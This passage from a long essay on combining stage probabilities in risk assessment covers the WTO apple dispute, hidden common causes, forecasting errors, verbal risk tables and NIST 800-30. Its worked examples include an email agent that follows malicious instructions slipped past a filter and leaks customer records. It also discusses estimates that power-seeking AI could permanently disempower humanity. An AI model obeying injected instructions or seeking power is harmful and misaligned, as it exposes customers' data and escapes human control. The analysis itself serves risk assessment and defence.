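Australia reasonably replied that any link between a word and an interval is somewhat arbitrary. The experts did not settle on an alternative. Sgrillo mentioned upper limits of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁶, and by New Zealand's arithmetic 10⁻¹² would mean one outbreak in 22 million years. Another expert, Tom Deckers, had accepted Australia's range for the transfer step as very low and therefore "true". Australia also argued that the fire blight assessment used the interval at just two points. New Zealand counted it in 22 of the assessment's 66 distributions, because the transfer step alone had 20 versions for different combinations of handlers and plants.

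The WTO Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding in November 2010. It reasoned that every later result in a semi-quantitative assessment depends on the link between words and numbers, so an interval that is too high for its word can inflate the final risk estimate. It held that such flaws alone were enough to make Australia's measures inconsistent with the rules, though it did not object to uniform distributions in general.

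The WTO adopted both reports on 17 December 2010 (University of Reading, 2010). *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) reported that Australia had ended its ban by the following September. The panel had faulted the negligible interval and had also found that several of the analysts' judgements lacked scientific support. The Appellate Body made no finding on how risky the apples were, so its ruling does not establish that New Zealand's much lower estimate was correct.

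Using numbers did make the mistake possible to find. If the transfer had only been rated Negligible and the overall likelihood Very low, nobody could have checked those ratings against 150 million apples. The Appellate Body noted that the same interval gives very different annual results for goods traded in large and small numbers. An assessor who borrows a scale therefore has to check its lowest band against the expected number of attempts. On the common scale, the upper limit of Negligible is 0.001 per attempt, a thousand times higher than Australia's limit, and the arithmetic midpoint of 0.0005 would mean an expected 50 occurrences in 100,000 attempts. A stage with a much lower probability than that needs its own estimate.

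## When one stage makes the next more likely

Multiplying unconditional probabilities goes wrong when stages are dependent, meaning that the occurrence of one changes the probability of another. For two stages, the size of the error follows directly from the chain rule:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(A) × [P(B given A) − P(B)]

The product of the unconditional probabilities is too low if B is more likely than usual once A has occurred, and too high if B is less likely. Either can happen without A causing B.

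### A hidden common cause

Suppose an attack has four stages and 20,000 people attempt it. Half are skilled and succeed at each stage with probability 0.9. The other half are unskilled and succeed at each stage with probability 0.1. For any one attacker, the stages are independent.

A tester who does not know about the two groups lets everyone try every stage, including people who failed an earlier one. At each stage 9,000 skilled and 1,000 unskilled attackers succeed, so every unconditional rate is 0.5. The product of the four rates is 0.0625 and the minimum is 0.5. The true compound probability is the average over the two groups:

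0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 0.328

The tester could have found this number without knowing about the groups, by counting only the attackers who had passed every earlier stage:

| After stage | Skilled attackers left | Unskilled attackers left | Total left | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | |
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 100 | 8,200 | 0.82 |
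| 3 | 7,290 | 10 | 7,300 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 1 | 6,562 | 0.90 |

The conditional rates multiply to 6,562/20,000, or 0.328. The rates rise from stage to stage because each stage eliminates most of the remaining unskilled attackers. After the first stage, nine in ten of the remaining attackers are skilled, so the second stage stops a much smaller share of them than it would of the whole group. Passing a stage is evidence that an attacker is skilled, but it does not help the attacker pass the next one.

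On the common scale, the product is Low, the minimum is High and the true probability is Medium. The product is too low by a factor of five, and the minimum is too high by a factor of 1.5. With ten such stages, the product drops to just under 0.001, which is Negligible, while the true probability is 0.17, which is still Medium. The product is then too low by a factor of almost 180, and the minimum is too high by a factor of three.

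If each attacker has the same chance of success, p, at every stage, any variation in p between attackers has this effect. For two stages, the compound probability is the average of p², which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. Here that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, whereas multiplying the unconditional rates leaves out the variance and gives 0.25.

Verbal ratings can hide the problem completely. In this example, every conditional and unconditional rate is High on the common scale. An assessor who replaces each High with its geometric midpoint of 0.71 gets a product of 0.25 with either kind of rate. The resulting rating of Medium is correct, but only because the midpoint happens to be well above the measured 0.5.

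If the assessor has only unconditional rates but is confident that earlier successes never make a later stage less likely, the compound probability must be between the product of those rates and the lowest of them. In this example the range is 0.0625 to 0.5, slightly narrower than the Fréchet bounds of 0 and 0.5.

The common cause can also be an unknown fact about a single system. Suppose there is only one attacker, who the assessor thinks is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. The arithmetic is the same, and the assessor's probability for the whole attack should be 0.328. Iskandar makes a related point about numerical risk models, whose inputs may share data sources, physical mechanisms or expert judgements. He writes that independence is a very common assumption in such models and is rarely examined.

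### Stages that work against each other

Dependence can also make the product too high. Suppose a company runs its email agent in two modes, each handling half of the messages. In one mode, the agent can open customer records, but a person writes the reply. In the other, the agent sends its own replies but cannot open records. A leak requires the agent to open a record and send the reply. Each stage has an unconditional probability of 0.5, so their product is 0.25 and their minimum is 0.5. The true probability of a leak is 0 because the two stages never occur in the same attempt. The chain rule correctly gives 0 because the conditional probability of the second stage, given the first, is 0.

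Less extreme cases are easy to miss when a company tests its safeguards separately. Suppose half of all malicious messages are blatant and half are subtle. An incoming filter misses 10 percent of the blatant ones and 70 percent of the subtle ones. The agent, tested with the filter switched off, follows 80 percent of the blatant instructions and 20 percent of the subtle ones. The separate tests would give a miss rate of 0.4 and an obedience rate of 0.5, which multiply to 0.2. But most of the messages that get past the filter are subtle, and the agent usually ignores those, so the true probability that a malicious message gets through and is followed is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.11.

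An attacker who learns this will stop sending blatant messages, and the probability will rise to 0.14. Any rating that relies on safeguards compensating for each other's weaknesses therefore also depends on the mix of attacks staying the same.

### Judging the whole pathway at once

Conditional ratings avoid these errors only if people can give them. Experts could instead estimate the likelihood of the whole pathway directly, but experiments suggest that people tend to overestimate it.

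Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between betting on a single event and betting on a series of such events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe some of the choices. Most people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row, drawn with replacement from a bag that was 90 percent red, to betting on one red marble from a bag that was half red. The seven draws had a probability of 0.9⁷, or 0.48, and the single draw had a probability of 0.50. People also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10 percent red, which had a probability of 0.52.

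Tversky and Kahneman explain both preferences by anchoring, in which people start from the probability of one draw, 90 or 10 percent, and adjust it too little. The minimum rule makes no adjustment, which may be part of why its results feel natural. Anchoring would also fit with the plant-health assessors' expectation that two "medium" answers would combine into "medium".

The two gambles in each pair differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the bias but not its size. The size may also depend on the situation. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique, whether they were causally linked, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. The results suggested that people use different strategies in different situations, so one correction factor is unlikely to work for every pathway.

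Experts often have to combine estimates given as words such as "likely", but nobody is taught to do arithmetic with such words (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021, *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*).

The marble experiments support splitting a pathway into stages and multiplying their probabilities, because anyone who did this would have got the correct answer of 0.48. But the draws were independent and their odds were known, so participants didn't have to judge how six successes should change their estimate for the seventh. Conditional ratings of a real pathway require that kind of judgement.

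### Six stages for Donald Trump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that people are so bad at estimating stage probabilities that they should not multiply them at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on a reference website, argues that people can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing stages that lead to it, giving each a probability and multiplying.

According to the entry, several errors contribute to making the combined probability too low. People use unconditional probabilities, or they try to use conditional ones but fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had occurred. They overlook other routes to the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary. They also prefer middling probabilities. If an event with a probability of 0.7 is split into six stages, the stages must average about 0.94, so someone who never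 goes above 0.8 will give the event at most 0.26. A sceptic who wants a low number also has a reason to list more stages.

The main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, from the early "free-for-all" to a possible fight at the party convention. Silver gave Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is a little under 2 percent.

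By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent. Trump then won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight, so the sixth stage was never a separate obstacle.

Arbital concedes that Silver may have been right to start with a low estimate. A variation on the hidden-cause example shows how. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate has a 10 percent chance of being strong and a 90 percent chance of being weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9, and a weak one with probability 0.3. The conditional probabilities for the six stages are then 0.36, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. They multiply to about 5 percent, yet a candidate who has passed four stages has a 74 percent chance of passing the other two. The forecaster can therefore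 say 5 percent in August and 74 percent in March without contradiction. Someone who gives 50 percent at every stage is assuming that passing four stages would not make the candidate more likely to pass the next.

The comparison with the markets is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew the polls, the delegate counts and which rivals were left, as well as that Trump had passed four stages. One surprising result is also weak evidence against a forecasting method, since events with a probability of 2 percent sometimes happen.

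Silver instead mainly blamed the lack of a formal statistical model, as Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*. The early percentages were "subjective odds", partly because the modern nomination process dates only from 1972 and so provides little data. In a passage of the review quoted in the MetaFilter discussion *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), Silver called 2 or 5 percent too low and said 10 or 15 percent would have been appropriate. The neuroscientist and election forecaster Sam Wang agreed about the missing model but also argued, in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), that the data had long pointed towards Trump.

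If a forecaster raises the probability of each of six stages from 50 to 70 percent, the overall probability rises more than sevenfold, from about 1.6 percent to 12 percent. Yet few people could say with confidence which of the two numbers was right for any one stage.

### Six premises for an AI catastrophe

The same dispute arose over a well-known estimate of the risk from AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity, destroying most of its potential. The argument has six premises, each conditional on the ones before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thought the result much too low. In Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the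 same premises get very different numbers, which Soares describes as off the cuff:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes feasible to build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
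| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 69% |

Carlsmith considered the 5 percent estimate uncertain. The result ranged from about 1 percent with low estimates for every premise to about 40 percent with high ones, and the central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with Carlsmith's mood. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10 percent. The report also warns that people may fail to imagine learning that the earlier premises are true, that adding premises tends to lower the final estimate, and that a catastrophe could happen even if some premises are false.

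Soares argues that these warnings did not go far enough. People who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. That is 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between the two. Soares also expects the stages to share a hidden cause. If the first one or two happen as described, something is probably driving the whole series, so the later probabilities should be much closer to 1.

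Carlsmith had tried to check for this with a three-premise version of the argument, whose probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent also multiply to about 5 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent and was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better test would give the two versions to different people.

Soares's own numbers give a rough measure of the effect. Soares gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent. The six-premise version came to 69 percent, so splitting the argument further lowered the total by eight percentage points. This difference is one person's quick estimate, but it is small compared with the gap between 5 and 77 percent. Most of the disagreement seems to be about AI, especially how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power and whether society would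 react to early disasters in time. Soares also takes the gap as a sign of significant disagreement about the subject itself.

The choice of which outcome to split into stages can matter more than the number of stages. Soares gives an example in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone trying to be cautious might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, and so a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith split catastrophe into stages instead, and similarly middling numbers gave a 5 percent chance of it.

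Carlsmith replied, in a response printed alongside Soares's comments, that humanity might well survive without all three conditions. For example, a competent research community might not be necessary if the problem is easy enough. Multiplying is valid only when every stage is required, and the stages of survival look less necessary than most of the stages of catastrophe. The premise about trillion-dollar damage, for instance, is part of almost any story in which humanity loses power.

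Carlsmith accepted part of the criticism about dependence. If AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage, humanity may be much more likely to lose power altogether, so Carlsmith was considering a higher number for the fifth premise. Raising that number alone from 40 to 80 percent would double the total to 10 percent.

### What splitting is good for

The chain rule is a theorem, so the errors come from the numbers people put into it. Yudkowsky nonetheless recommends abandoning the method. The usual alternative is to guess the probability of the whole pathway, and the marble experiments suggest that such guesses are too high. Carlsmith notes that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things have to go right, and that a bias in one method does not show that another is better.

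This matters most for vivid stories. Suppose an attacker needs seven steps to steal customer records, and each has a 90 percent chance of working once the previous ones have. The attack is slightly more likely to fail than to succeed, but a detailed account of it can seem convincing because each step follows naturally from the last. Splitting the attack into stages makes the assessor look for the step that might not work. Tversky and Kahneman see the same bias behind unwarranted optimism about plans that succeed only if every event in a series occurs, such as the development of a new product.

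Yudkowsky criticised the software engineer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) defended splitting the estimate into stages and replied that his probabilities were already conditional. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that simulating a revived person would be too expensive, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he was not looking for extra stages to justify scepticism.

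Kaufman conceded that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. His first version also had so many catch-all categories that the chance of failure for "other reasons" added up to 75 percent, which he had not noticed while filling in the categories one at a time.

Kaufman pointed out that two disputed forecasts could not settle whether splitting helps in general, and offered a more ordinary example. Businesses often estimate what share of people will become customers by estimating each step on the way to a purchase. Kaufman thought this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The example is good but favours splitting, because a shop has counts that Silver and Carlsmith lacked. It can count how many of the people who reach the payment page go on to pay, so its rates are already conditional.

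An assessor without counts can at least write the condition into the question. For the email agent's final check, the question could be: "A malicious instruction has reached the agent, the agent has followed it, and it has opened another customer's records. How often does the check miss the reply?" The assessor can also ask what sort of attacker or message would get that far, since the answer may reveal a common cause.

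In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith suggested making any such cause a premise of its own. If Trump's skill as a campaigner was what mattered, a forecaster should have estimated that skill directly, while leaving some chance that he could win without it. In the example with two groups of attackers, this means rating the pathway separately for each group. The results are 0.656 for skilled attackers and 0.0001 for unskilled ones, and their average is the correct 0.328. The company can also see from the separate ratings that nearly all of its risk comes from skilled attackers, which it could not see from the four rates of 0.5.

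If the company can run tests, it can measure conditional rates directly by counting only the attempts that reach each stage. However, few attempts reach the last one. At the geometric midpoints of the email agent's ratings, only about 35 of 1,000 malicious messages would reach the final check, and about one would get past it, which is far too little data for a reliable failure rate. Testers can get more data by saving replies that the agent wrote under malicious instructions and running the check on many of those, provided that the saved replies resemble the ones real attackers would produce. Ordinary mail would also supply thousands of cases, but testing the check on it would not measure how often the check fails during an attack.

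## Looking up ratings two at a time in a table

With a two-way table, the assessor looks up the combined rating of two stages instead of multiplying their probabilities. For a pathway of more than two stages, the assessor uses the chained rule. They combine the first two stages, treat the result as the rating of one event, combine that with the third stage, and so on through the last stage, which takes three lookups for a four-stage pathway.

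With conditional ratings, looking up two at a time applies the chain rule of probability to words instead of numbers. After two lookups, the email agent's combined rating is the likelihood that the instruction arrived, the agent followed it and the agent had the access it needed. The final check's rating is conditional on all three. The procedure is therefore sound in principle, and its accuracy depends on what the cells contain and how much information each lookup loses.

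### Four published tables

Horigan and colleagues reproduce four tables from animal-health assessments. One is the minimum table, which Rinchen and colleagues used for rabies in Bhutan. The bird-flu table comes from an assessment of whether migratory birds would bring H5N1 to Europe, the salmon table from one on parasitic worms in farmed salmon, and the averaging table from a model of African swine fever control. These are the cells that matter most for the examples (two of the tables say Moderate instead of Medium):

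| Pair of ratings | Minimum table | Bird-flu table | Salmon table | Averaging table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, High | High | High | Medium | High |
| High, Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| High, Low | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Medium, Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Medium, Low | Low | Low | Very low | Medium |
| Low, Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Low |
| Medium, Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | not used |
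| Low, Very low | Very low | Negligible | Extremely low | not used |
| High, Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Medium |

The bird-flu table differs from the minimum table only when both ratings are Low or Very low. In those cases, a Low lowers the other rating by one level and a Very low lowers it by two, much as multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. A rating of Medium or above never reduces a lower rating. The salmon table lowers the result more often, and even two Highs give Medium.

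The averaging table was designed for steps that are independent of each other or where the risk can rise from one step to the next, as when an infection spreads and more animals carry it. Combining High with Negligible to get Medium may make sense for those steps, but not for a pathway, where a stage that almost never occurs makes the whole harm almost impossible.

For the email agent, the salmon table combines High and Medium into Medium, combines that with the second Medium to get Low, and combines that with the final check's Low to get Very low. The other tables give different answers:

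| Stages | Minimum table | Bird-flu table | Salmon table | Averaging table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Low, Low | Low | Negligible | Extremely low | Low |
| High, Medium, Medium, Low (email agent) | Low | Low | Very low | Medium |

None of these tables, as Horigan and colleagues print them, assigns a probability to each word, so whether an answer is right depends on the probability bands the assessor has in mind. On the common scale, three stages rated Low have a compound probability below 0.001, so only Negligible is correct. For the email agent, the possible range runs from Negligible to Low. The minimum and bird-flu tables give Low, and the salmon table gives Very low, which matches the product of the geometric midpoints. The averaging table gives Medium, which is outside the possible range.

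Horigan and colleagues warn that the bird-flu table could underestimate the risk when a pathway has few stages. This can happen on DAFF's scale, where two stages with probabilities of 0.25 are both Low and their product, 0.0625, is also Low, but the table gives Very low. It cannot happen on the common scale, because each cell gives the highest band possible for that pair of ratings. An assessor who borrows a table therefore has to check it against the bands in use.

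### When the order changes the answer

The salmon table can give different ratings depending on the order in which stages are combined, whereas multiplication gives the same product in any order. Suppose three stages are rated High, High and Medium. The two Highs combine into Medium, and Medium with Medium gives Low. If the assessor lists the stages as High, Medium, High, the first lookup gives Medium, and Medium with High stays Medium. If the High stages each have a probability of 0.9 and the Medium stage 0.45, the compound probability is 0.36, which is Medium on the common scale, so the first order gives a rating that is too low.

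Many pathways have no natural order. The email agent has access to customer records before any message arrives, so an assessor could reasonably list access as the first stage. The salmon table rates this pathway Very low in any order, but the averaging table gives Medium for seven of the 12 possible orders and High for the other five.

The result also depends on how the stages are grouped. Animal-health assessments usually rate entry (the disease arrives) and exposure (it reaches susceptible animals) separately before combining them. With the salmon table, combining four High stages one at a time gives Medium. If two stages belong to entry and two to exposure, each pair gives Medium, and the two Mediums combine into Low. Four stages at 0.9 have a compound probability of 0.66, which is High, so both results are too low.

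The minimum and bird-flu tables avoid this problem because they give the same answer however the ratings are ordered or grouped. A designer can check a table for the problem by combining every set of three ratings in every order. A six-level scale has only 56 such sets.

### Why long pathways stall

Under the salmon table, two Medium stages give Low and three give Very low, and adding more Medium stages doesn't lower the rating further. If each stage has a probability of 0.3, the correct rating on the common scale is Low for three stages, Very low for four or five, and Negligible for six or more. The table's rating is therefore too low for three stages and too high for six or more. When the stages are rated Low, the combined rating stops falling at Extremely low. In the minimum and bird-flu tables, any number of Medium stages gives Medium.

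Looking up ratings two at a time introduces rounding errors. Each lookup returns only a word, so the next lookup can't account for whether the underlying probability was near the top or bottom of its band. On the common scale, where most of the lower bands span a factor of ten, a stage with a probability of 0.3 should lower the pathway's probability by about half a band. A table can only lower the rating by a whole band or leave it unchanged, and it gives the same result every time the same pair of ratings comes up.

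Changing the cells does not solve this. Suppose a table never raises a rating when a stage is added, and the assessor keeps adding stages with the same rating. If one lookup leaves the result unchanged, all later lookups will too, so the pathway's rating stalls. Preventing a stall above Negligible requires every lookup to lower the rating by at least one level. On a six-level scale, a pathway of six High stages would then be rated Negligible, although six stages with a probability of 0.95 each have a compound probability of 0.74.

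Adding levels to the scale makes the rounding finer. Horigan and colleagues report that some assessors blame short scales for overestimated risks, but also note that extra levels can reduce confidence in the result when data are scarce. If Low were split in two at 0.032, a stage at 0.3 could count as one full step, but experts would have to tell a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.05. Assessors can avoid repeated rounding by assigning numbers to the words and rounding only at the end, but they are then using the multiplicative rule instead of the table.

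Holt and colleagues address a related loss in their plant-health scheme. Assessors choose a wide or narrow spread around each rating, and software applies the table to every combination and adds up the frequencies. The result might be High with a frequency of 28 percent, rather than just High. The frequencies show how unsure the assessors were about the ratings, but the rounding remains because each cell in the table still contains one word.

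Bhutan's rabies ratings show how much the choice of table can matter. The salmon table uses the same six words as the Bhutan assessment. Under the minimum table, the likelihood of rabies entering with a pet dog was Low with or without existing controls. The salmon table gives Very low without the controls and Extremely low with them, so the rating reflects some benefit from the check-up and the highway checkpoint.

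For stray dogs with controls in place, the ratings are Medium, Medium, Very low and Very low. The salmon table reduces the first three to Extremely low, and combining that with the last Very low gives a range, "Negligible-very low". An assessor cannot use a range as the input for another lookup. The top of the range is also higher than Extremely low, but the probability of both events occurring cannot be higher than the probability of either one. The cell for the same two ratings in the opposite order has "Negligible-extremely low", so one of the two cells is probably a misprint. Combining the four stages in reverse order avoids the cell and gives Extremely low.

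### The NIST table that exceeds its inputs

Information security has a widely used table with a more basic fault. Besides letting organisations choose their own combining rule, NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the full title of Special Publication 800-30, provides an example table. It combines the likelihood that a threat event begins with the likelihood that it then causes harm. The daggers mark ratings that are above the lower of the two inputs:

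| Likelihood | Harm: Very Low | Harm: Low | Harm: Moderate | Harm: High | Harm: Very High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event begins: Very Low | Very Low | Very Low | Low† | Low† | Low† |
| Event begins: Low | Very Low | Low | Low | Moderate† | Moderate† |
| Event begins: Moderate | Low† | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High† |
| Event begins: High | Low† | Moderate† | Moderate | High | Very High† |
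| Event begins: Very High | Low† | Moderate† | High† | Very High† | Very High |

Fourteen of the 25 cells are higher than the lower of their two inputs, but the probability of both events cannot exceed that of the less likely one. In seven of those cells, harm is rated more likely than the event that causes it. No cell is below the lower input, so the table never accounts for two doubtful stages being less likely together than either is alone. In 21 cells, the result is the average of the two levels, rounded down.

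The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* objects to the table using the example of an attack meant to knock a website offline. The attack is moderately likely, and the site's old equipment makes it almost certain to succeed. The table combines Moderate and Very High into High, so it rates an outage as more likely than the attack that would cause it. NIST also gives each rating a range on a scale from 0 to 100. If these ranges are read as percentages, Moderate covers 21 to 79 and Very High covers 96 to 100, so the probability of an outage is between 20 and 79 percent, which is below the 80 percent where High starts.

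The institute promotes a rival numerical method, also called FAIR, and ends the post by recommending it, so its wider claims call for some care, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The institute also proposes a replacement table that keeps NIST's words. For each pair, it multiplies the lower ends of the two ranges, then the upper ends, and looks up the word for the midpoint of the two products. For example, Moderate and Very High give about 50, which is Moderate.

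This method works for the two likelihoods in NIST's procedure, but it would fail on a longer pathway. The product of two Moderate likelihoods ranges from 4 to 62 percent, and the midpoint, 33 percent, is also Moderate. Chaining the rule would therefore rate any number of Moderate stages as Moderate.

A footnote in NIST's guide describes the ratings as scores based on evidence and judgement, and "not likelihood in the strict sense of the term". This is a possible defence, because the ratings need not obey the rules of probability if they only set priorities. The institute replies that a 0 to 100 scale looks very much like probability, and that good probability estimates also rest on evidence and judgement.

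Other parts of the guide make the footnote harder to rely on. For accidents and errors, NIST defines Moderate as between one and ten times a year and High as between 10 and 100 times. An error that happens five times a year and almost always causes harm is rated High overall, which on the same scale would mean at least ten harmful errors a year. The guide's final risk table also labels its likelihood axis as the likelihood that the event "occurs and results in adverse impact", which is a compound probability.

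Richard Goyette defended the guide in a comment on the institute's post. According to the FAIR Institute's *Examining a Defense of NIST 800-30*, he argued that strict likelihoods would mislead when the past doesn't predict the future well, and that analysts should use their judgement about things like an attacker's abilities. He also objected that the institute's criticism assumes a dependency between the table's two axes. The institute answered that numerical estimates can include the same judgements, with wide ranges where experts are unsure. On the axes, it pointed out that the table would make sense only if Moderate meant something different for attacks than for outages, a difference NIST does not define.

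The institute's argument is stronger than Goyette's, although Goyette's is given here only as the institute describes it. Using judgement to rate the inputs does not justify an output rating higher than both the evidence supports and the limit set by those inputs. NIST describes its tables as examples that organisations can adapt, so a company can switch to the minimum rule and still follow the guide.

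The fault can change the final decision. If an outage would have a High impact, NIST's risk table rates the risk High when the overall likelihood is High, but only Moderate when the likelihood is Moderate. A cautious organisation might accept ratings that are too high, but the likelihood table raises some ratings more than others. Suppose one attack has a 25 percent chance of beginning and a 97 percent chance of then causing harm, while another has chances of 90 and 75 percent. The likelihood table rates the first High and the second Moderate, although their compound probabilities are 24 and 68 percent, so the organisation would deal with the less likely attack first.

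### Errors that no table can avoid

A better table would correct that example, but some reversals are unavoidable. Cox, Babayev and Huber (2005), in *Some Limitations of Qualitative Risk Rating Systems*, compared verbal and numerical ratings of the risks from antimicrobial drugs used in animals. They showed that verbal systems meeting seemingly reasonable conditions can reverse the order of two risks and can produce ratings that give little information about the size of the risks.

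Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, retells their example with two germs that terrorists might use. Each germ gets three scores from 1 to 6, where 3 and 4 count as Medium and 5 and 6 as High. A germ scoring 3, 3 and 6 is Medium, Medium, High, while one scoring 4, 4 and 4 is Medium on all three. The words put the first germ ahead, but if the scores multiply, it has 54 and the other has 64. (Rozell misprints the 54 as 36, which leaves the order the same.)

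The same thing happens with stages. On the common scale, stages at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.6 are Medium, Medium and High, and stages at 0.4 each are all Medium. The salmon table rates the first pathway Low and the second Very low, although the second has the higher compound probability (0.064 against 0.014). The minimum and bird-flu tables avoid this reversal by rating both pathways Medium. A designer must either give these two sets of words the same rating or risk a reversal, because either pathway can be the more likely one, depending on where the probabilities fall in their bands. Rozell notes that the problem disappears if each word stands for a single value, but then two risks with the same rating must really be equal.

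Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved related limits for matrices of likelihood and severity, where risk is probability times severity. For example, even the modest requirement that every risk in a red cell (the highest category) be greater than every risk in a green cell (the lowest) means that a red cell can never share an edge with a green one. Risk changes along the shared edge, so a point just inside the red cell near the edge's low end has a smaller risk than a point just inside the green cell near the high end.

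The argument also applies to two-way tables if a second probability replaces severity. Wherever neighbouring cells contain different words, some pairs of probabilities must be ranked in the wrong order. Under the minimum table, for example, two stages at 0.11 give Medium, while stages at 0.45 and 0.09 give Low. Their products are 0.012 and 0.041, so the pathway rated Low is more than three times as likely. A matrix designer can separate red and green cells with yellow ones, but the scale has no word between Low and Medium.

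Cox also asks that small changes in the inputs should not move a risk straight from green to red, a condition called betweenness. Holt and colleagues checked their own tables against a stricter version, under which no result should skip a level, and found that one table could jump from low to high. The bird-flu table can also skip a level, since two Lows give Very low and two Mediums give Medium. Raising both stage probabilities from 0.09 to 0.11 therefore moves the rating up two levels, while the compound probability rises only from 0.008 to 0.012.

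These proofs show that errors must exist, but how often the errors matter depends on the risks being compared. Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The matrices can do worse than chance when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe.

Likelihood tables can fail in the same way when frequently attempted attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a table rates each probability Low below 0.5 and High above it, then combines two Lows into Low, a Low and a High into Medium, and two Highs into High. Suppose also that each attack's probability of being attempted and its probability of succeeding once attempted add up to 0.75. An attack with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.15 is rated Medium, with a product of 0.09, while one with 0.4 and 0.35 is rated Low, with a product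 of 0.14. Every attack rated Medium is less likely than every attack rated Low, so a company would do better to ignore the table. The minimum rule would rate all these attacks Low.

### Assessors who refuse to calculate with tables

Horigan and colleagues cite two assessments that did not use tables to combine ratings, one on pet dogs catching the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA and one on whether walkers in the countryside could spread foot and mouth disease during an outbreak. The assessors objected that such tables give a false impression of rigour, lose information at each step, and treat very different estimates as equal if they fall in the same category. They set out their reasoning in writing instead, which let them say where the evidence was weakest.

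Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds that combining unreliable ratings makes the problem worse. By Wall's account of the research, people treat probabilities between about 0.92 and 0.99 as if they were certain. This is harmless for one stage, but ten stages at 0.92 have a combined probability of only 0.43. A table that rates any number of High stages as High overall produces the same error.

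Rozell prefers a very simple numerical model or plain expert judgement, which at least does not hide its subjectivity behind a method that looks objective. However, people who judge a whole pathway at once tend to overestimate how likely the series of events is. A written argument is also harder to check than a table, because readers can rerun Bhutan's ratings through different cells but can't do the same with a paragraph in which an assessor weighs four stages and concludes "low".

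Tables may be more useful for starting a discussion than for settling it. Julian Talbot (2018), who defends risk matrices while listing their faults, thinks the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. Horigan and colleagues report a similar suggestion, that tables should be used to illustrate results, not to calculate them. They still recommend using a stated table for conditional probabilities, and consider consistent and open use more important than which table an assessor picks. Stating the table does let readers repeat the lookups, but using it consistently helps less. If a table's combined rating stops falling as steps are added, it will do so for every long pathway, and three Low ratings can combine to anything from Low to Negligible depending on the table.

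Holt and colleagues' scheme gives the tables a smaller role. Assessors first write down their own overall rating for each section, then see the rating the tables produce from their answers to the individual questions. If the two differ, they look for the reason. The assessor may have overlooked a stage that the tables include, or may have given one factor more weight than the general rule does, perhaps rightly.

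## Several pathways and repeated attempts

A risk matrix usually ranks a harm, which may occur through several pathways and over thousands of attempts. A rating that is accurate for one attempt at one pathway can therefore be far too low for the harm as a whole.

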